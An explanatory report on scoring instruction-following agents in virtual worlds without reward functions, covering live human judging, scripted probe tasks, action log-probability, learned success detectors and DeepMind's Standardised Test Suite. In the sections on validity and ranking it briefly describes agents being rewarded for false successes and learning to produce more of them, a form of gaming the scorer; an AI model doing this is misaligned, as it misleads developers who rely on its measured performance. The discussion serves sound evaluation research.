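# How instruction-following agents in virtual worlds are scored when no reward function exists

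## Why instructions in open worlds come without a reward function

Instruction-following agents are computer programs that control a character in a virtual world and act on requests in ordinary language, such as "take the ball from the shelf". The requests come from a person or sometimes from another program. Google DeepMind built several of the best-known agents. Starting in 2020, it developed the Playhouse agents, which handled toys and household objects in a simulated home. Its later agents, SIMA and SIMA 2, play commercial video games using the picture on the screen and keyboard and mouse commands. Other researchers built STEVE-1 and Voyager for Minecraft, a game of digging, crafting and building in a world of blocks. Usually nothing in the virtual world records whether an agent did what it was asked, so developers need another way to judge how good an agent is and whether a new version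 is better than the last.

### Rewards, and worlds that have none

The *environment* is the virtual world, and the *agent* is the program that acts in it. Several times a second, the agent receives an observation, typically the current picture plus any text, and returns an action such as a key press or mouse movement. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a time limit or a stop, and a *trajectory* is the full record of its observations and actions. A *reward function* is a rule that turns what happens in the environment into a number. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of training methods that adjust an agent over many episodes to increase that number.

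Many games come with a reward function. An arcade game has a score counter, and chess has checkmate. The reward depends only on what happened, so it can be written as R(τ), where τ is the trajectory. When an agent follows an *instruction*, a request in ordinary language, the reward also depends on what the person asked for. The same walk to the kitchen is a success if the person said "go to the kitchen" and a failure if the person said "stay here". The reward function therefore needs the instruction g as a second input, R(τ, g), and it has to be correct for anything people ask, which varies widely. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Interactive Agents Group, 2020), from a DeepMind project, reports 610,608 recorded episodes in which one person instructed another in a virtual playroom. The people giving the instructions produced 320,144 different utterances.

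Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) give the example instruction "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, the paper on the first SIMA agent. No game has a counter for that because, as they put it, commercial games do not exist to report on arbitrary language tasks.

Reward functions can be hard to write even with access to a game's data. DeepMind built the Playhouse itself and could look up where every object was. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the Interactive Agents Team (2021) still judged it infeasible to program reward functions for the Playhouse, because the range of possible interactions is vast and unpredictable and because what satisfies a person is often ambiguous or subjective. Much earlier work in reinforcement learning could leave aside the questions of which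 goal to pursue and how to measure progress towards it. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) call both questions unavoidable in open worlds, where players choose their own aims.

One way to train an agent without a reward is to copy people. In *behavioural cloning*, developers record human play and train the agent to predict, from everything the player had seen so far, what the player did next. Training lowers the quantity

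L(θ) = −Σₜ ln π_θ(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ),

averaged over the recorded episodes. Here π_θ(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) is the probability that an agent with parameters θ gives to the action aₜ that the person really took, after the observations up to that moment. The Playhouse recordings came from pairs of people, a *setter* who gave instructions and a *solver* who carried them out, and the agent learned to do the solver's part. Starting from human feedback alone would have been hopelessly slow. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, as the Interactive Agents Group reckoned, a person has to watch about a thousand episodes before there is a single success to reward.

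Cloning can train an agent without a reward function, but it doesn't provide a score. L measures how closely the agent's choices match a person's at each moment. This is a poor substitute for a score because, as *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) explains, a player does nothing much of the time, and L weighs each idle moment as heavily as the one grasp on which the task depends. An agent could therefore do well on L by predicting the idle moments, yet fail the task because it never picks anything up.

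### "Lift the cup"

Suppose a programmer decides to write the rule after all, for one short instruction: "lift the cup".

Tests of whether an agent has lifted an object set different heights. The Interactive Agents Group wrote a playroom test of the form "Lift an X", in which the agent had to raise the object above 1 metre within two minutes. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, asked a simulated robot hand for 0.5 metres and accepted anything that stayed above 0.4 metres for one second. *VLMgineer* (2025), also on robots, requires 0.25 metres for a box and gives partial credit between 0 and 1 for how far the box has travelled towards its target. These figures suit different bodies and rooms, so they do not contradict each other, but they can give different verdicts on the same cup. A cup held steadily at half a metre passes both robotics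 tests and fails the playroom test. A cup jerked above a metre for a fraction of a second and then dropped passes the playroom test, which sets no minimum time, but fails the test that requires a full second. The right height may also vary with the object, as the Interactive Agents Team point out.

A reward function must also specify which cup counts. In *Lift the drum*, a Playhouse test from *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (2022), lifting any drum earns the reward, and lifting any other object ends the episode with zero. The playroom rule treats wrong objects the same way. If cups were scored like this, an agent that takes the nearer of two cups would pass even if the speaker wanted the other one, while an agent that first picks up a plate to clear the way would fail.

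People run into the same ambiguity with each other. In one recorded episode, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. The keyboard fit the instruction, but the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. The Interactive Agents Group counted the episode as a success.

An agent might lift the cup but also knock over the table, which none of these lifting rules covers. A programmer can ignore the table, fail the episode because of it, or record the damage separately. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), which concerns agents that use websites, records such problems separately. A model reviews each attempt and must answer questions about side effects, pointless repetition and efficiency before it answers whether the agent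 succeeded, so that it considers possible problems before giving a verdict. Attempts are still selected as training data based on the success answer.

A slight change in an instruction's wording can change what a scoring rule must check. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of a request to set a cup down near the speaker. A usable rule would have to handle the many ways of phrasing and fulfilling the request, ignore the cup's colour, and define "near". If the speaker said "the red cup", the rule would have to check colour too. Rules can also be wrong. *Reward Engine* (2026), which covers agents for office work, warns that a newly drafted check may read the wrong column of a table or accept a near miss, and calls for testing each check on labelled counterexamples before anyone relies on it.

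### Scorers and their distance from the speaker

Whatever decides whether an episode succeeded is the *scorer*, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes that it marks as successful. Developers have used five main kinds:

- The person who gave the instruction judges the result live, which researchers call *interactive evaluation*.
- Another person watches a video of the episode afterwards and compares it with the instruction.
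- A *scripted check*, which is hand-written code, tests the game state, the on-screen text or the agent's actions.
- A learned *success detector*, a model that developers train or prompt for this purpose, says whether a recorded episode fulfils an instruction.
- A *model judge*, a general language or vision-language model (the latter takes in images as well as text), scores episodes in response to a prompt.

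A learned scorer whose output developers use to train the agent, and not just to grade it, is a *reward model*.

The setter knows which cup they meant and whether the spilled tea matters. A viewer of the video shares the setter's language and common sense but has to infer the rest. In the aeroplane and keyboard example, someone with only the words and the solver's view has little reason to object. A detector trained on such viewers' verdicts is further from the setter's intention, since at best it reproduces what people concluded about other episodes. A model judge may have no verdicts from this world, in which case it relies on what similar requests usually mean in its training data.

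With a scripted check, the programmer decides everything about what counts as success before the episode begins. In the playroom tests, the program also issued the instruction, so there was no speaker whose meaning the programmer could misinterpret. The check relied only on the programmer's idea of what people generally mean by "lift".

The person who gave an instruction can still misjudge whether the agent followed it. People get distracted, or feel generous towards an agent that nearly succeeded, whereas code applies the same threshold in every episode. Live judging also occupies a person for the whole of each episode, so developers keep looking for substitutes.

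*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) formalizes the role of an evaluator that stands in for the true reward. The evaluator receives a text record of what an observer would have seen and may not consult the true reward. In that paper's setting, a true reward does exist, for example in the final state of a database, but querying it is expensive, slow or risky. An instruction to build a pile of rocks has no true reward to query, and the nearest thing to one is the opinion of the person who asked for the pile.

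### Validity and the ways to lose it

A score is *valid* if it measures what people take it to measure, which here is whether the agent did what the speaker meant. A *false success* is an episode that the scorer passes although the agent did not do what the speaker meant, such as lifting the wrong cup under a rule that accepts any cup. In a *false failure*, the scorer fails an agent that did what the speaker meant. For example, the agent raises the right cup to 90 centimetres and the speaker is satisfied, but a rule that requires 1 metre gives a score of zero. *OSReward* (2026), which covers models that judge computer-using agents, uses the term false success for the acceptance of incomplete tasks. Both kinds of error do more damage when the scorer is also the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating fallible verdicts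 as the truth can bias what the agent learns. An agent rewarded for false successes can learn to produce more of them.

Strict thresholds and short time limits also lower success rates for both people and programs, so developers often report a *human baseline*, the score that people get on the same tasks under the same scorer.

A success rate can mislead even when the scorer judges every episode correctly. Abi Raad and colleagues describe a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent that has copied human play may cut the carrot because that is what people do with those objects, without relying on the instruction. If the instruction was to cut the carrot, the scorer is right to record a success, but cannot tell from that episode whether the agent would have acted differently if asked to put the knife away.

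*Language conditionality* is the degree to which behaviour depends on the instruction rather than on what the scene suggests. To measure it, Abi Raad and colleagues recommend scenes that allow a variety of actions and, ideally, several instructions from one starting state. For example, an agent that ignores the words and always cuts the carrot succeeds in every episode if that is the only instruction tested, but in only a quarter of episodes if the same kitchen is used equally often for four instructions, each requiring a different behaviour. As another control, the Interactive Agents Group trained a version of their agent with no language input and compared it with the full version.

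### Ranking agents and judging episodes

Developers often want to know only which of two agents is better, and a scorer can be good enough for that while being unreliable about any single episode. Let p be the share of episodes in which an agent truly does what the speaker meant. Let f be the share of true failures that the scorer wrongly passes, and m the share of true successes that it wrongly fails. The success rate that the developer sees is

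q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p.

As long as the scorer's miss rate m and false-positive rate f are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a higher true success rate p always gives a higher measured rate q. For example, if a scorer mislabels 20% of successes and 20% of failures, an agent with a true rate of 60% is measured at 56%, and one with a true rate of 40% at 44%. Given enough episodes, the scorer still ranks the agents correctly, but the measured rates are wrong, and an agent that never succeeds would be measured at 20%.

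The weak point is the assumption that scoring errors affect all agents equally. Suppose the weaker agent has a habit, such as stopping with its hand beside the cup, that leads the scorer to pass half of its failures. Its measured success rate rises from 44% to 62%, and it overtakes the better agent. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) objects on these grounds to the common practice of testing model judges on individual responses without regard to which system produced them. It aims to measure a judge's bias for or against particular systems, which can distort a ranking in ways that average accuracy does not reveal.

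Most evidence on how often rankings survive comes from judges of chatbots and of answers about images, so it applies to virtual worlds only by analogy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model judges compare pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. All five agreed only weakly with the individual votes, partly because each vote reflected one user's taste. Two of the judges still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters had, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical order), but another judge's correlation was 0.17. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, found judges of image-based answers whose scores tended to rise and fall with human ratings but were poor predictors of the rating for any one answer. On a scale from one to five, the range needed to capture the human rating nine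 times in ten was about three points wide.

A high rank correlation can also make a scorer look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of widely differing quality is enough to raise the correlation, because almost any scorer can tell the very good from the very bad. Developers more often need to compare two strong versions of the same agent, and a scorer with an excellent overall correlation may not help them do that. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that some automatic evaluators of language models ranked systems well only within particular ranges of ability.

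## Playhouse agents judged by live users, scripted tasks and action prediction

DeepMind scored the same Playhouse agents in several ways. People gave the agents instructions live, other people judged recordings, programs checked a handful of simple tasks, and an automatic metric measured how well each agent predicted what a person would do next. The agents date from 2020 and 2021, and newer ones have long outperformed them, but researchers still encounter the same disagreements between scoring methods.

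### The Playhouse and its language games

The Interactive Agents Group began in 2020 with a single L-shaped room, the Playroom, whose longest walls were 6 to 10 metres. Every episode had a new layout, with two to four pieces of furniture and four to twelve small objects, such as rubber ducks, mugs and toy trains, in random colours and sizes. In 2021 the Interactive Agents Team extended this to the Playhouse, a set of adjoining rooms that might include a pantry or a bathroom. Each player, human or agent, controls a robot body that can walk, look around, move objects and type messages. The agents received images of 96 by 72 pixels.

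People played *language games*. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a hint such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter walked around to see what was in the room, made up a concrete instruction and typed it to the solver. In 2020, the setter pressed a key to end the episode once satisfied or sure that the solver had failed. Otherwise it ended after two minutes. According to DeepMind (2022), hundreds of people took part over the years.

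The prompts were a compromise between free play and full scripts. People left to play as they liked might have settled into a few favourite activities and skipped simple skills, such as recognising an object, that an agent has to learn first. Full scripts would have forced the researchers to think of every kind of request in advance. In 2021 they also collected *free-form* instructions, for which the setter could choose any request that roughly resembled the prompted kind. One setter told the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock. Free-form instructions are closer to what a user might really say, but they are harder to score. Researchers can report results for prompted lifting and counting tasks separately, but they would probably struggle to write a check in advance for a request like the tennis ball one.

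All the agents learned mainly by behavioural cloning. The best 2020 agent was also trained to match instructions to pictures, and it received a reward when a second network, trained to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent, classified its play as human. The reward depended on resemblance to human play rather than success at the task, so a convincing imitation of a clumsy person would earn it too. For the 2021 agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), the researchers dropped the second network and collected longer episodes. Each episode lasted five minutes and had about four instructions, with 778,808 different instructions in all.

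### Live judgement and its price

In MIA's evaluation, a person played the setter and the agent played the solver. The setter then marked the interaction as either a success or a failure. The setters played much as they had with human partners and did not try to make the agent fail.

In the 2020 procedure, by contrast, people gave the instructions live, but other raters judged the agent's performance later from recordings. The 2021 scores are therefore more likely to reflect what the speaker wanted.

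Live evaluation is slow. In 2022 the Interactive Agents Team put the average at about 2,200 episodes per agent, each lasting 5 minutes and containing about 3.5 instructions. That comes to roughly 183 hours of human time per agent, more than four working weeks for one person, and yields verdicts on about 7,700 instructions. A measured success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point if those verdicts were independent, but the true margin is wider because scores vary between setters and between sessions with the same setter. The agent also has to run fast enough to keep up with the person, and DeepMind's best agent at the time, with 165 million parameters, was too slow for live evaluation.

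A less obvious problem is that setters adapt to the agent. The Interactive Agents Team noticed that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, so the agents were not all tested on equally hard instructions. For example, a setter whose partner has just failed to find a duck is unlikely to ask next for three ducks in a row.

Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of easy instructions and 60% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 80% and 40%. With equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, A scores 75% and B scores 60%. If setters see B struggling and make 80% of its instructions easy, its score rises to 72%. At 90% easy, B scores 76% and overtakes A, although it is worse at both kinds of task and every verdict is correct. Running more episodes only measures the distorted rate more precisely. The obvious remedy is to give every agent the same instructions, as DeepMind did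 in its later test suite of replayed situations.

### How often the agents succeeded

The Interactive Agents Group had already used a simple form of replay in 2020. They took episodes that the agents had not trained on, repeated the human setter's movements and words exactly, and let an agent respond. Raters could skip back and forth through the resulting video, and they marked whether the agent succeeded and, if so, when. The method was fast enough to collect about 10,000 rated episodes for each agent.

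However, a replayed setter cannot react, so the researchers had to leave out two prompts, one asking the solver to hand something over and one asking for two things in a row. The setter also occasionally got in the agent's way. Raters counted only the first answer to a question, so an agent that corrected a wrong answer still failed.

An agent trained by cloning alone succeeded in 20% of episodes when judged this way. Adding the training in matching words to pictures and recognising objects raised this to 37%, and the second network raised it to 47%. The best agent, which also trained on replays of human setters, reached 57.02%. Agents without vision or without language input stayed below 5%, while human solvers succeeded in over 90% of episodes.

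With live setters, the best agent scored 59.01%, and the four agents that the Interactive Agents Group tested live ranked in the same order as before, with similar scores. If the setters had gone much easier on the weak agents, those agents should have gained more from the switch to live play. Perhaps the assigned prompts gave the setters little opportunity to go easy on them. The best agent may have gained slightly because a live setter can step out of its way.

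The raters were fairly consistent. When several people rated the same episode, individual verdicts on the best agent matched the majority 88% of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The disagreements came partly from carelessness and partly from real ambiguity, such as how close "near" is. The researchers did not try to separate the two.

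In the results of their 2021 paper, the Interactive Agents Team give MIA's success rate with cooperative people as "over 70%". They explain that this is 75% of the rate that people achieved in the same role, so the human rate was about 93%. The abstract gives 75% as MIA's success rate itself.

The rooms, episode length and judges all changed between the two years, so the results of 59% and 70% are not directly comparable. In a fairer comparison, a version of MIA trained on the 2020 data beat the earlier cloning agent by an average of 20% on the single-room scripted tasks, even though the earlier agent had learned with extra information from the simulator.

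### Six scripted tasks

In the scripted tasks, called *probe tasks*, a program plays the setter. It issues an instruction from a template and then checks the result. The Interactive Agents Group had six of these tasks in 2020, three on actions and three on questions, and typically ran 1,000 episodes of each. The scores below are percentages.

| Task | What the program accepts | People | Best agent | Cloning only | No vision |
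|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go near an X | Within 1 metre, in 30 seconds | 84 | 69 | 35 | 17 |
| Lift an X | Right kind of object above 1 metre | 93 | 79 | 13 | 0 |
| Put an X near a Y | Any X within 1 metre of any Y | 65 | 37 | 14 | 2 |
| What colour is the X? | An answer on the list of allowed colours | 73 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| Is there an X in the room? | The correct yes or no | 80 | 72 | 59 | 56 |
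| How many X are there? | The correct number, from zero to five | 85 | 28 | 27 | 28 |

The best agent's counting score was no better than that of an agent that received no picture at all. Zero, one and two were the most common correct answers, so an agent could score 28% by guessing sensibly. Without the last column, a reader might mistake that figure for a weak ability to count. The yes-or-no question has the same problem to a lesser degree. The agent without vision scored 56%, and the best agent gained only 16 points more from being able to see.

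People succeeded at putting one object near another only 65% of the time, although the task is easy for adults. They received no feedback on whether they had passed, and the Interactive Agents Group concluded that people's sense of when a task was done did not always match the programmed criterion. The agent's 37% on this task is therefore better compared with 65% than with 100%.

The same rule is also too lenient. The episode ends in success as soon as an X is within a metre of a Y, so an agent passes if it carries the duck past the ball without putting it down, or if it carries the ball to the duck.

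Questions with open answers are even harder to code. For a colour question, the programmer has to list every acceptable reply beforehand, and people looking at the same toy might say "blue", "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue". The Interactive Agents Team found that MIA did badly on colour questions in 2021, but could not conclude that it was bad at colours, because the list might have missed valid answers. Nobody could write such a list for a question like "what are you looking at right now". Even on counting questions, which look the easiest to score, scores moved by up to 30% when the researchers later corrected their scoring rule.

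Scripted tasks are quick to run, and a researcher can easily see from the results that an agent is, for example, good at lifting but bad at counting. The tasks were used only for evaluation, never as a reward, although the Interactive Agents Group used the average score on them to decide which training run to keep and when to stop it. This favours agents that happen to do well on these tasks, so their scores are probably slightly too high.

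Coverage is the larger problem. The Interactive Agents Team pointed out in 2022 that an agent could excel at one manipulation task and be unable to speak, and its score on that task would not show this. Later projects have kept scripted checks for the tasks they suit. For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team use the game's internal state or on-screen text where they can and have people judge the remaining tasks from videos.

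### Predicting the next action

The cheapest measure needs neither a judge nor a finished task. Researchers hold back some recordings of people, show them to the agent step by step, and compute the average log-probability that the agent gives to what the person did:

ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ ln π_θ(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ),

where T is the number of steps. This is the cloning loss with its sign reversed, averaged over steps and measured on recordings outside the training data. The best possible value is zero, for an agent that predicts every action with certainty.

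An episode of 400 steps lasts about 27 seconds at the 2020 agents' rate of 15 actions per second. In a simplified example, the person does nothing (a "null action") in 399 of the steps and grasps the cup in one.

| | Probability of each null action | Probability of the grasp | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.052 |
| Agent B | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.042 |

Agent B has the better score, but at the moment when the person grasps the cup, B would grasp it once in a hundred tries and A would grasp it sixty times. Raising the probability of the grasp from 0.01 to 0.60 improves the average by ln(60)/400, or about 0.010. Raising the probability of the null actions from 0.95 to 0.97 improves it by about 0.021, roughly twice as much.

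Real recordings are less extreme, but players in the 2021 data were idle 69% of the time on average. The Interactive Agents Group shortened every run of idle steps to two steps before training. This helps, but it leaves in all the routine walking and turning, which also outnumber the grasps.

The two agents trained with the second network predicted human actions worse than the agents without it, but human raters preferred them, and they did as well or better on the scripted tasks. In 2021 the Interactive Agents Team tried the standard method of stopping training when the loss on held-back recordings was lowest. Agents stopped at that point always did worse with human judges and on the scripted tasks. Log-probability is still useful for spotting a training run that has gone wrong, but it correlated only loosely with live users' judgments of which agent was more capable.

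Recent work on robots shows that the problem persists. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of controller to pick up a ball with an inexpensive robot arm and compared their prediction errors with the results of 930 real attempts. The controller with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this mismatch between error and success arises because the controllers had to predict different distances ahead, which makes their errors hard to compare. But two controllers that predicted equally far ahead and had almost equal errors succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Nearly the whole gap came from attempts in which the arm never started to move. Demonstrations cannot expose that fault, because the demonstrator always moves. When Cowling cut the idle period from the start of the worst controller's training recordings, its successes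 rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, an improvement that the prediction errors had not indicated.

One remedy is to measure prediction error only during the decisive stretches of each demonstration, such as a grasp. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, used a vision-language model to mark these stretches and made small corrections for timing and for how the robot executes its predictions. Across 27 controllers in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success went from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always accompanied higher success. That is a large improvement for a quick measure, but Huang and colleagues present it as a way to speed up development, not as a replacement for real attempts.

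### Training a model to predict the raters

By 2020 the Interactive Agents Group had a large collection of episodes that people had judged, so it tried to automate the judging. Its *evaluation models* are early examples of success detectors. The main one learned from episodes in which one person carried out another's instruction. Raters had passed 93.27% of these, so a model that always answered "success" would be right 93% of the time. The group therefore trained the model on equal numbers of successes and failures, and reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, as does random guessing.

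The model takes 32 frames, evenly spaced from the instruction to the end of the episode. An image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the words of the instruction are converted in a similar way. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, combines the two and produces a probability of success. To make up for the shortage of failures, the researchers also swapped instructions between successful episodes and trained the model to recognise the mismatches. For example, a video of someone lifting a duck can be paired with an instruction to lift a train and used as an example of failure.

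The model reached a balanced accuracy of 82.17% on human episodes that it had not trained on, but only 62.47% on episodes by the best agent. Extra human raters averaged 90.24% across people and agents. The timing of success explains part of the model's drop. Human setters ended an episode soon after the solver succeeded, so success usually came near the end of the video. The agents' episodes ran for a fixed time, and success often came early.

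The model nevertheless estimated each agent's overall success rate well. Across many versions of the agent, its estimates tracked the human ratings with an R² of 0.923 (1 is a perfect fit). An estimate can be close even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if false successes and false failures roughly cancel. The very wide range of ability, from nearly random agents to human players, also helped the fit. In terms of the miss rate m and false-positive rate f from the earlier formula, a balanced accuracy of 62.47% means that 1 − m − f is only about 0.25. If the agent's success rate rose by ten points while the error rates stayed constant, the model's estimate would rise by about 2.5 points.

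So the model could probably identify a clearly better training method, but its comparisons of two close variants were doubtful, and using its output as a reward was risky. The researchers hoped to train agents directly on the output of such a model, and DeepMind later did this with reward models built from other human judgements. Although this model trained only on human episodes, the researchers chose its design partly by testing candidates on two earlier agents, which helped make it work on agents.

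An early model for questions and answers did worse. It ranked the agents almost correctly but overestimated how often they succeeded, probably because people rarely answered wrongly in the recordings it learned from.

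## The Standardised Test Suite: replayed situations judged from video

Live evaluation gave each Playhouse agent different instructions, and the scripted tasks covered only the few kinds of request that a program could check. In 2022 the Interactive Agents Team tried to avoid both problems with the Standardised Test Suite (STS). Every agent faces the same situations and instructions, which come from recordings of real play and so are as natural as those in live evaluation. Human annotators later judge videos of what the agent did, so nobody has to write a rule for success.

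### From a recorded episode to a score

The team chose 16 categories of behaviour and picked ten scenarios for each, or 160 in all. Each scenario consists of an instruction and the events that led up to it. The scenarios were meant to represent the behaviour the team wanted to evaluate (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*). Each category counts for one sixteenth of the score, however often people make that kind of request. An agent that is very bad at something people rarely ask for therefore loses more on the suite than it would with live users.

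To run a scenario, the simulator restores the original layout of the rooms and replays the setter's movements and words step by step. The agent receives the images and text, but at first its body repeats the human solver's recorded actions. These *forced actions* continue until the setter has given the instruction. At this takeover point, the agent takes control and has to complete the task.

The forced actions give the agent the history it may need to understand the instruction. For example, a setter may say "now put it next to the other one", which makes sense only to someone who saw what came before. The forced actions also put every agent in the same place when the instruction arrives. In the 2020 replays, the agent moved freely from the beginning, so it might have been elsewhere in the room by the time the setter spoke.

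A drawback of the suite is that the agent never faces the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. In a live episode with three or four instructions, an agent that drops the duck behind the sofa starts the next task with the duck still there, whereas in the suite it starts from a situation left by a competent person. The suite is therefore probably a better measure of performance on single instructions than over a whole five-minute session.

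After the takeover point, the agent's behaviour is partly random, because it draws each action from a set of probabilities. The team therefore ran each agent ten times from the same takeover point and recorded each attempt, called a *continuation*. An annotator watched each video and marked it as a success or a failure. The agent's score is the share of continuations marked as successes,

S = (1/1600) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ,

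where yᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent succeeded in continuation j of scenario i and 0 otherwise. The team then ranked the agents by S.

In one scenario the setter said "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", and the human solver in the original recording did so. Agents then took over from the same point, and the annotators marked one continuation as a success. Two others failed. As the Interactive Agents Team show in pictures, the agent picked up the yellow candle instead of the pillow in one, and touched a cushion instead of the candle in the other. If an agent succeeded in six of its ten continuations, the scenario would add 0.6 to the sum of the scenario averages.

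The instruction is partly ambiguous. The setter did not say whose right "right of" refers to, and "with pillow" could describe the yellow candle rather than name the tool. People settle most of this at a glance, but not necessarily in the same way, and two annotators with different readings would give different marks to the same video.

The ten continuations of each scenario reduce the effect of the agent's luck, but they don't add new situations. If all 1,600 verdicts were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If an agent instead always succeeds or always fails at a given scenario, ten attempts give no more information than one, and the margin is nearly 8 points. The larger margin applies when estimating how the agent would do on other scenarios like these. The margin is smaller when comparing two agents on these 160 scenarios, because both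 have faced the same easy and hard ones.

### What the suite saves

The suite needs 1,600 verdicts per agent, against about 7,700 in a live evaluation. If an annotator spent one minute on each video, a figure assumed for illustration, evaluating an agent would take about 27 hours instead of 183, and fewer annotators could do the work. Most of the saving would come from needing fewer verdicts, since the time per verdict would fall only from about 1.4 minutes to 1. Using fewer verdicts is easier to justify when every agent gets the same instructions.

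Annotators also do not have to wait for the agent, because a computer can produce many continuations at once, in advance, for them to watch later. The agent can therefore run more slowly than live play requires. The version of MIA with 165 million parameters was too slow for live users, but the Interactive Agents Team could score an agent of that size on a later version of the suite, which had 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people tried to challenge the agent.

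When the Interactive Agents Team introduced the suite, they compared it with ImageNet and MNIST, collections of images that people label once and researchers can then use to test any number of programs. The suite's scenarios can be reused in the same way, but people must judge 1,600 new videos for every new agent, because nobody can label a continuation before the agent has produced it.

### How closely the suite agrees with live users

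The team used live users' judgements as the standard for comparing measures that don't need live users. The suite's ranking of agents had a rank correlation of 0.81 with live evaluation, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for the log-probability of human actions.

The correlations in the table below come from the Interactive Agents Team; the other two columns were calculated for this report. The third column converts each correlation into the chance that the measure ranks two randomly chosen agents in the same order as live users do, compared with 50% for random guessing. This conversion assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

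| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Pairs in the same order | Approximate 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 73% | 0.22 to 0.86 |
| Action log-probability | 0.46 | 66% | −0.02 to 0.77 |

The intervals are wide because there were few agents. The p-values published with the correlations imply about 19 of them. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. With 19 agents, it is about 0.003 for a correlation of 0.64 and just under 0.05 for 0.46.) For a correlation r among n agents, the approximate interval is

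tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)) ).

The term under the root is a variance estimate that Tabatabai, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, recommend for their own measures of correlation. With n = 19, the three intervals overlap heavily. If the true correlation were 0.6 for the suite and 0.8 for the scripted tasks, the published figures would not be very surprising.

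Overlapping intervals do not establish whether the correlations differ, though. All three measures rank the same agents and are compared with the same live scores, so the correlations share some chance error, which cancels when they are compared. In *cocor*, a paper on software for comparing correlations, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) argue that the difference should be tested directly. They also warn against the common mistake of concluding that two correlations differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not.

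Williams's t, one of the tests in their software, can be applied here under different assumptions about how strongly the measures correlate with each other. The suite's lead over log-probability is significant at the 5% level if the two measures correlate at a little over 0.4. Its lead over the scripted tasks is significant only if that correlation is about 0.85 or more. At 0.7, the p-value is about 0.15. So the suite very likely ranks agents better than log-probability does, but its advantage over the scripted tasks, though plausible, is much less certain with 19 agents.

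Even if the two correlations were equal, the suite would still have the advantage of covering requests for which nobody can write a check.

#### Agents of one family

The 19 agents were mostly variants of one design, the imitation-trained MIA, and some were deliberately handicapped. This affects how far the figure of 0.81 applies to other agents.

Variants of one design tend to fail in similar ways. If they all fumble when grasping objects, annotators and live users will both see it, and the two methods will agree. A differently built agent might fail in ways that look fine on video but annoy a person in live play, such as pausing for a long time or never asking what an unclear instruction meant. Testing nineteen related agents cannot show whether the suite would rank such an agent correctly. The intervals in the table do not account for this, because the formula treats the agents as independent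 draws from the population of interest.

The other problem is that a wide range of ability can inflate a correlation. Automatic scores in machine translation have the same problem. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that a few unusually bad or good systems can make a score correlate highly with human judgement, regardless of how well it does so among the rest. That finding concerns Pearson's correlation, which is sensitive to how far away an outlier lies. The suite's figure is a rank correlation, which treats the worst agent only as last, so a single outlier distorts it less, although a group of weak agents can still raise it.

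Correlations can be much weaker among systems with similar scores. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of text-summarising systems whose automatic scores differed by as little as they commonly do in practice. For these pairs, the correlation of ROUGE, a widely used score based on shared words, with human judgements fell to nearly zero. The suite uses human judges, so there is no reason to expect its correlation to fall that far, but it would also be weaker among similar agents. If the errors in the suite's ranking are equally large for all agents, we calculate that a correlation of 0.81 would drop to about 0.4 among agents whose suite scores are only a third as spread out as those of the original 19.

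#### Noise in the standard itself

Some of the disagreement between the suite and live evaluation may come from flaws in live evaluation. The Interactive Agents Team use it as the standard for comparison but call it noisy, partly because nobody can control exactly what the human setters ask. Setters also gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which the suite prevents.

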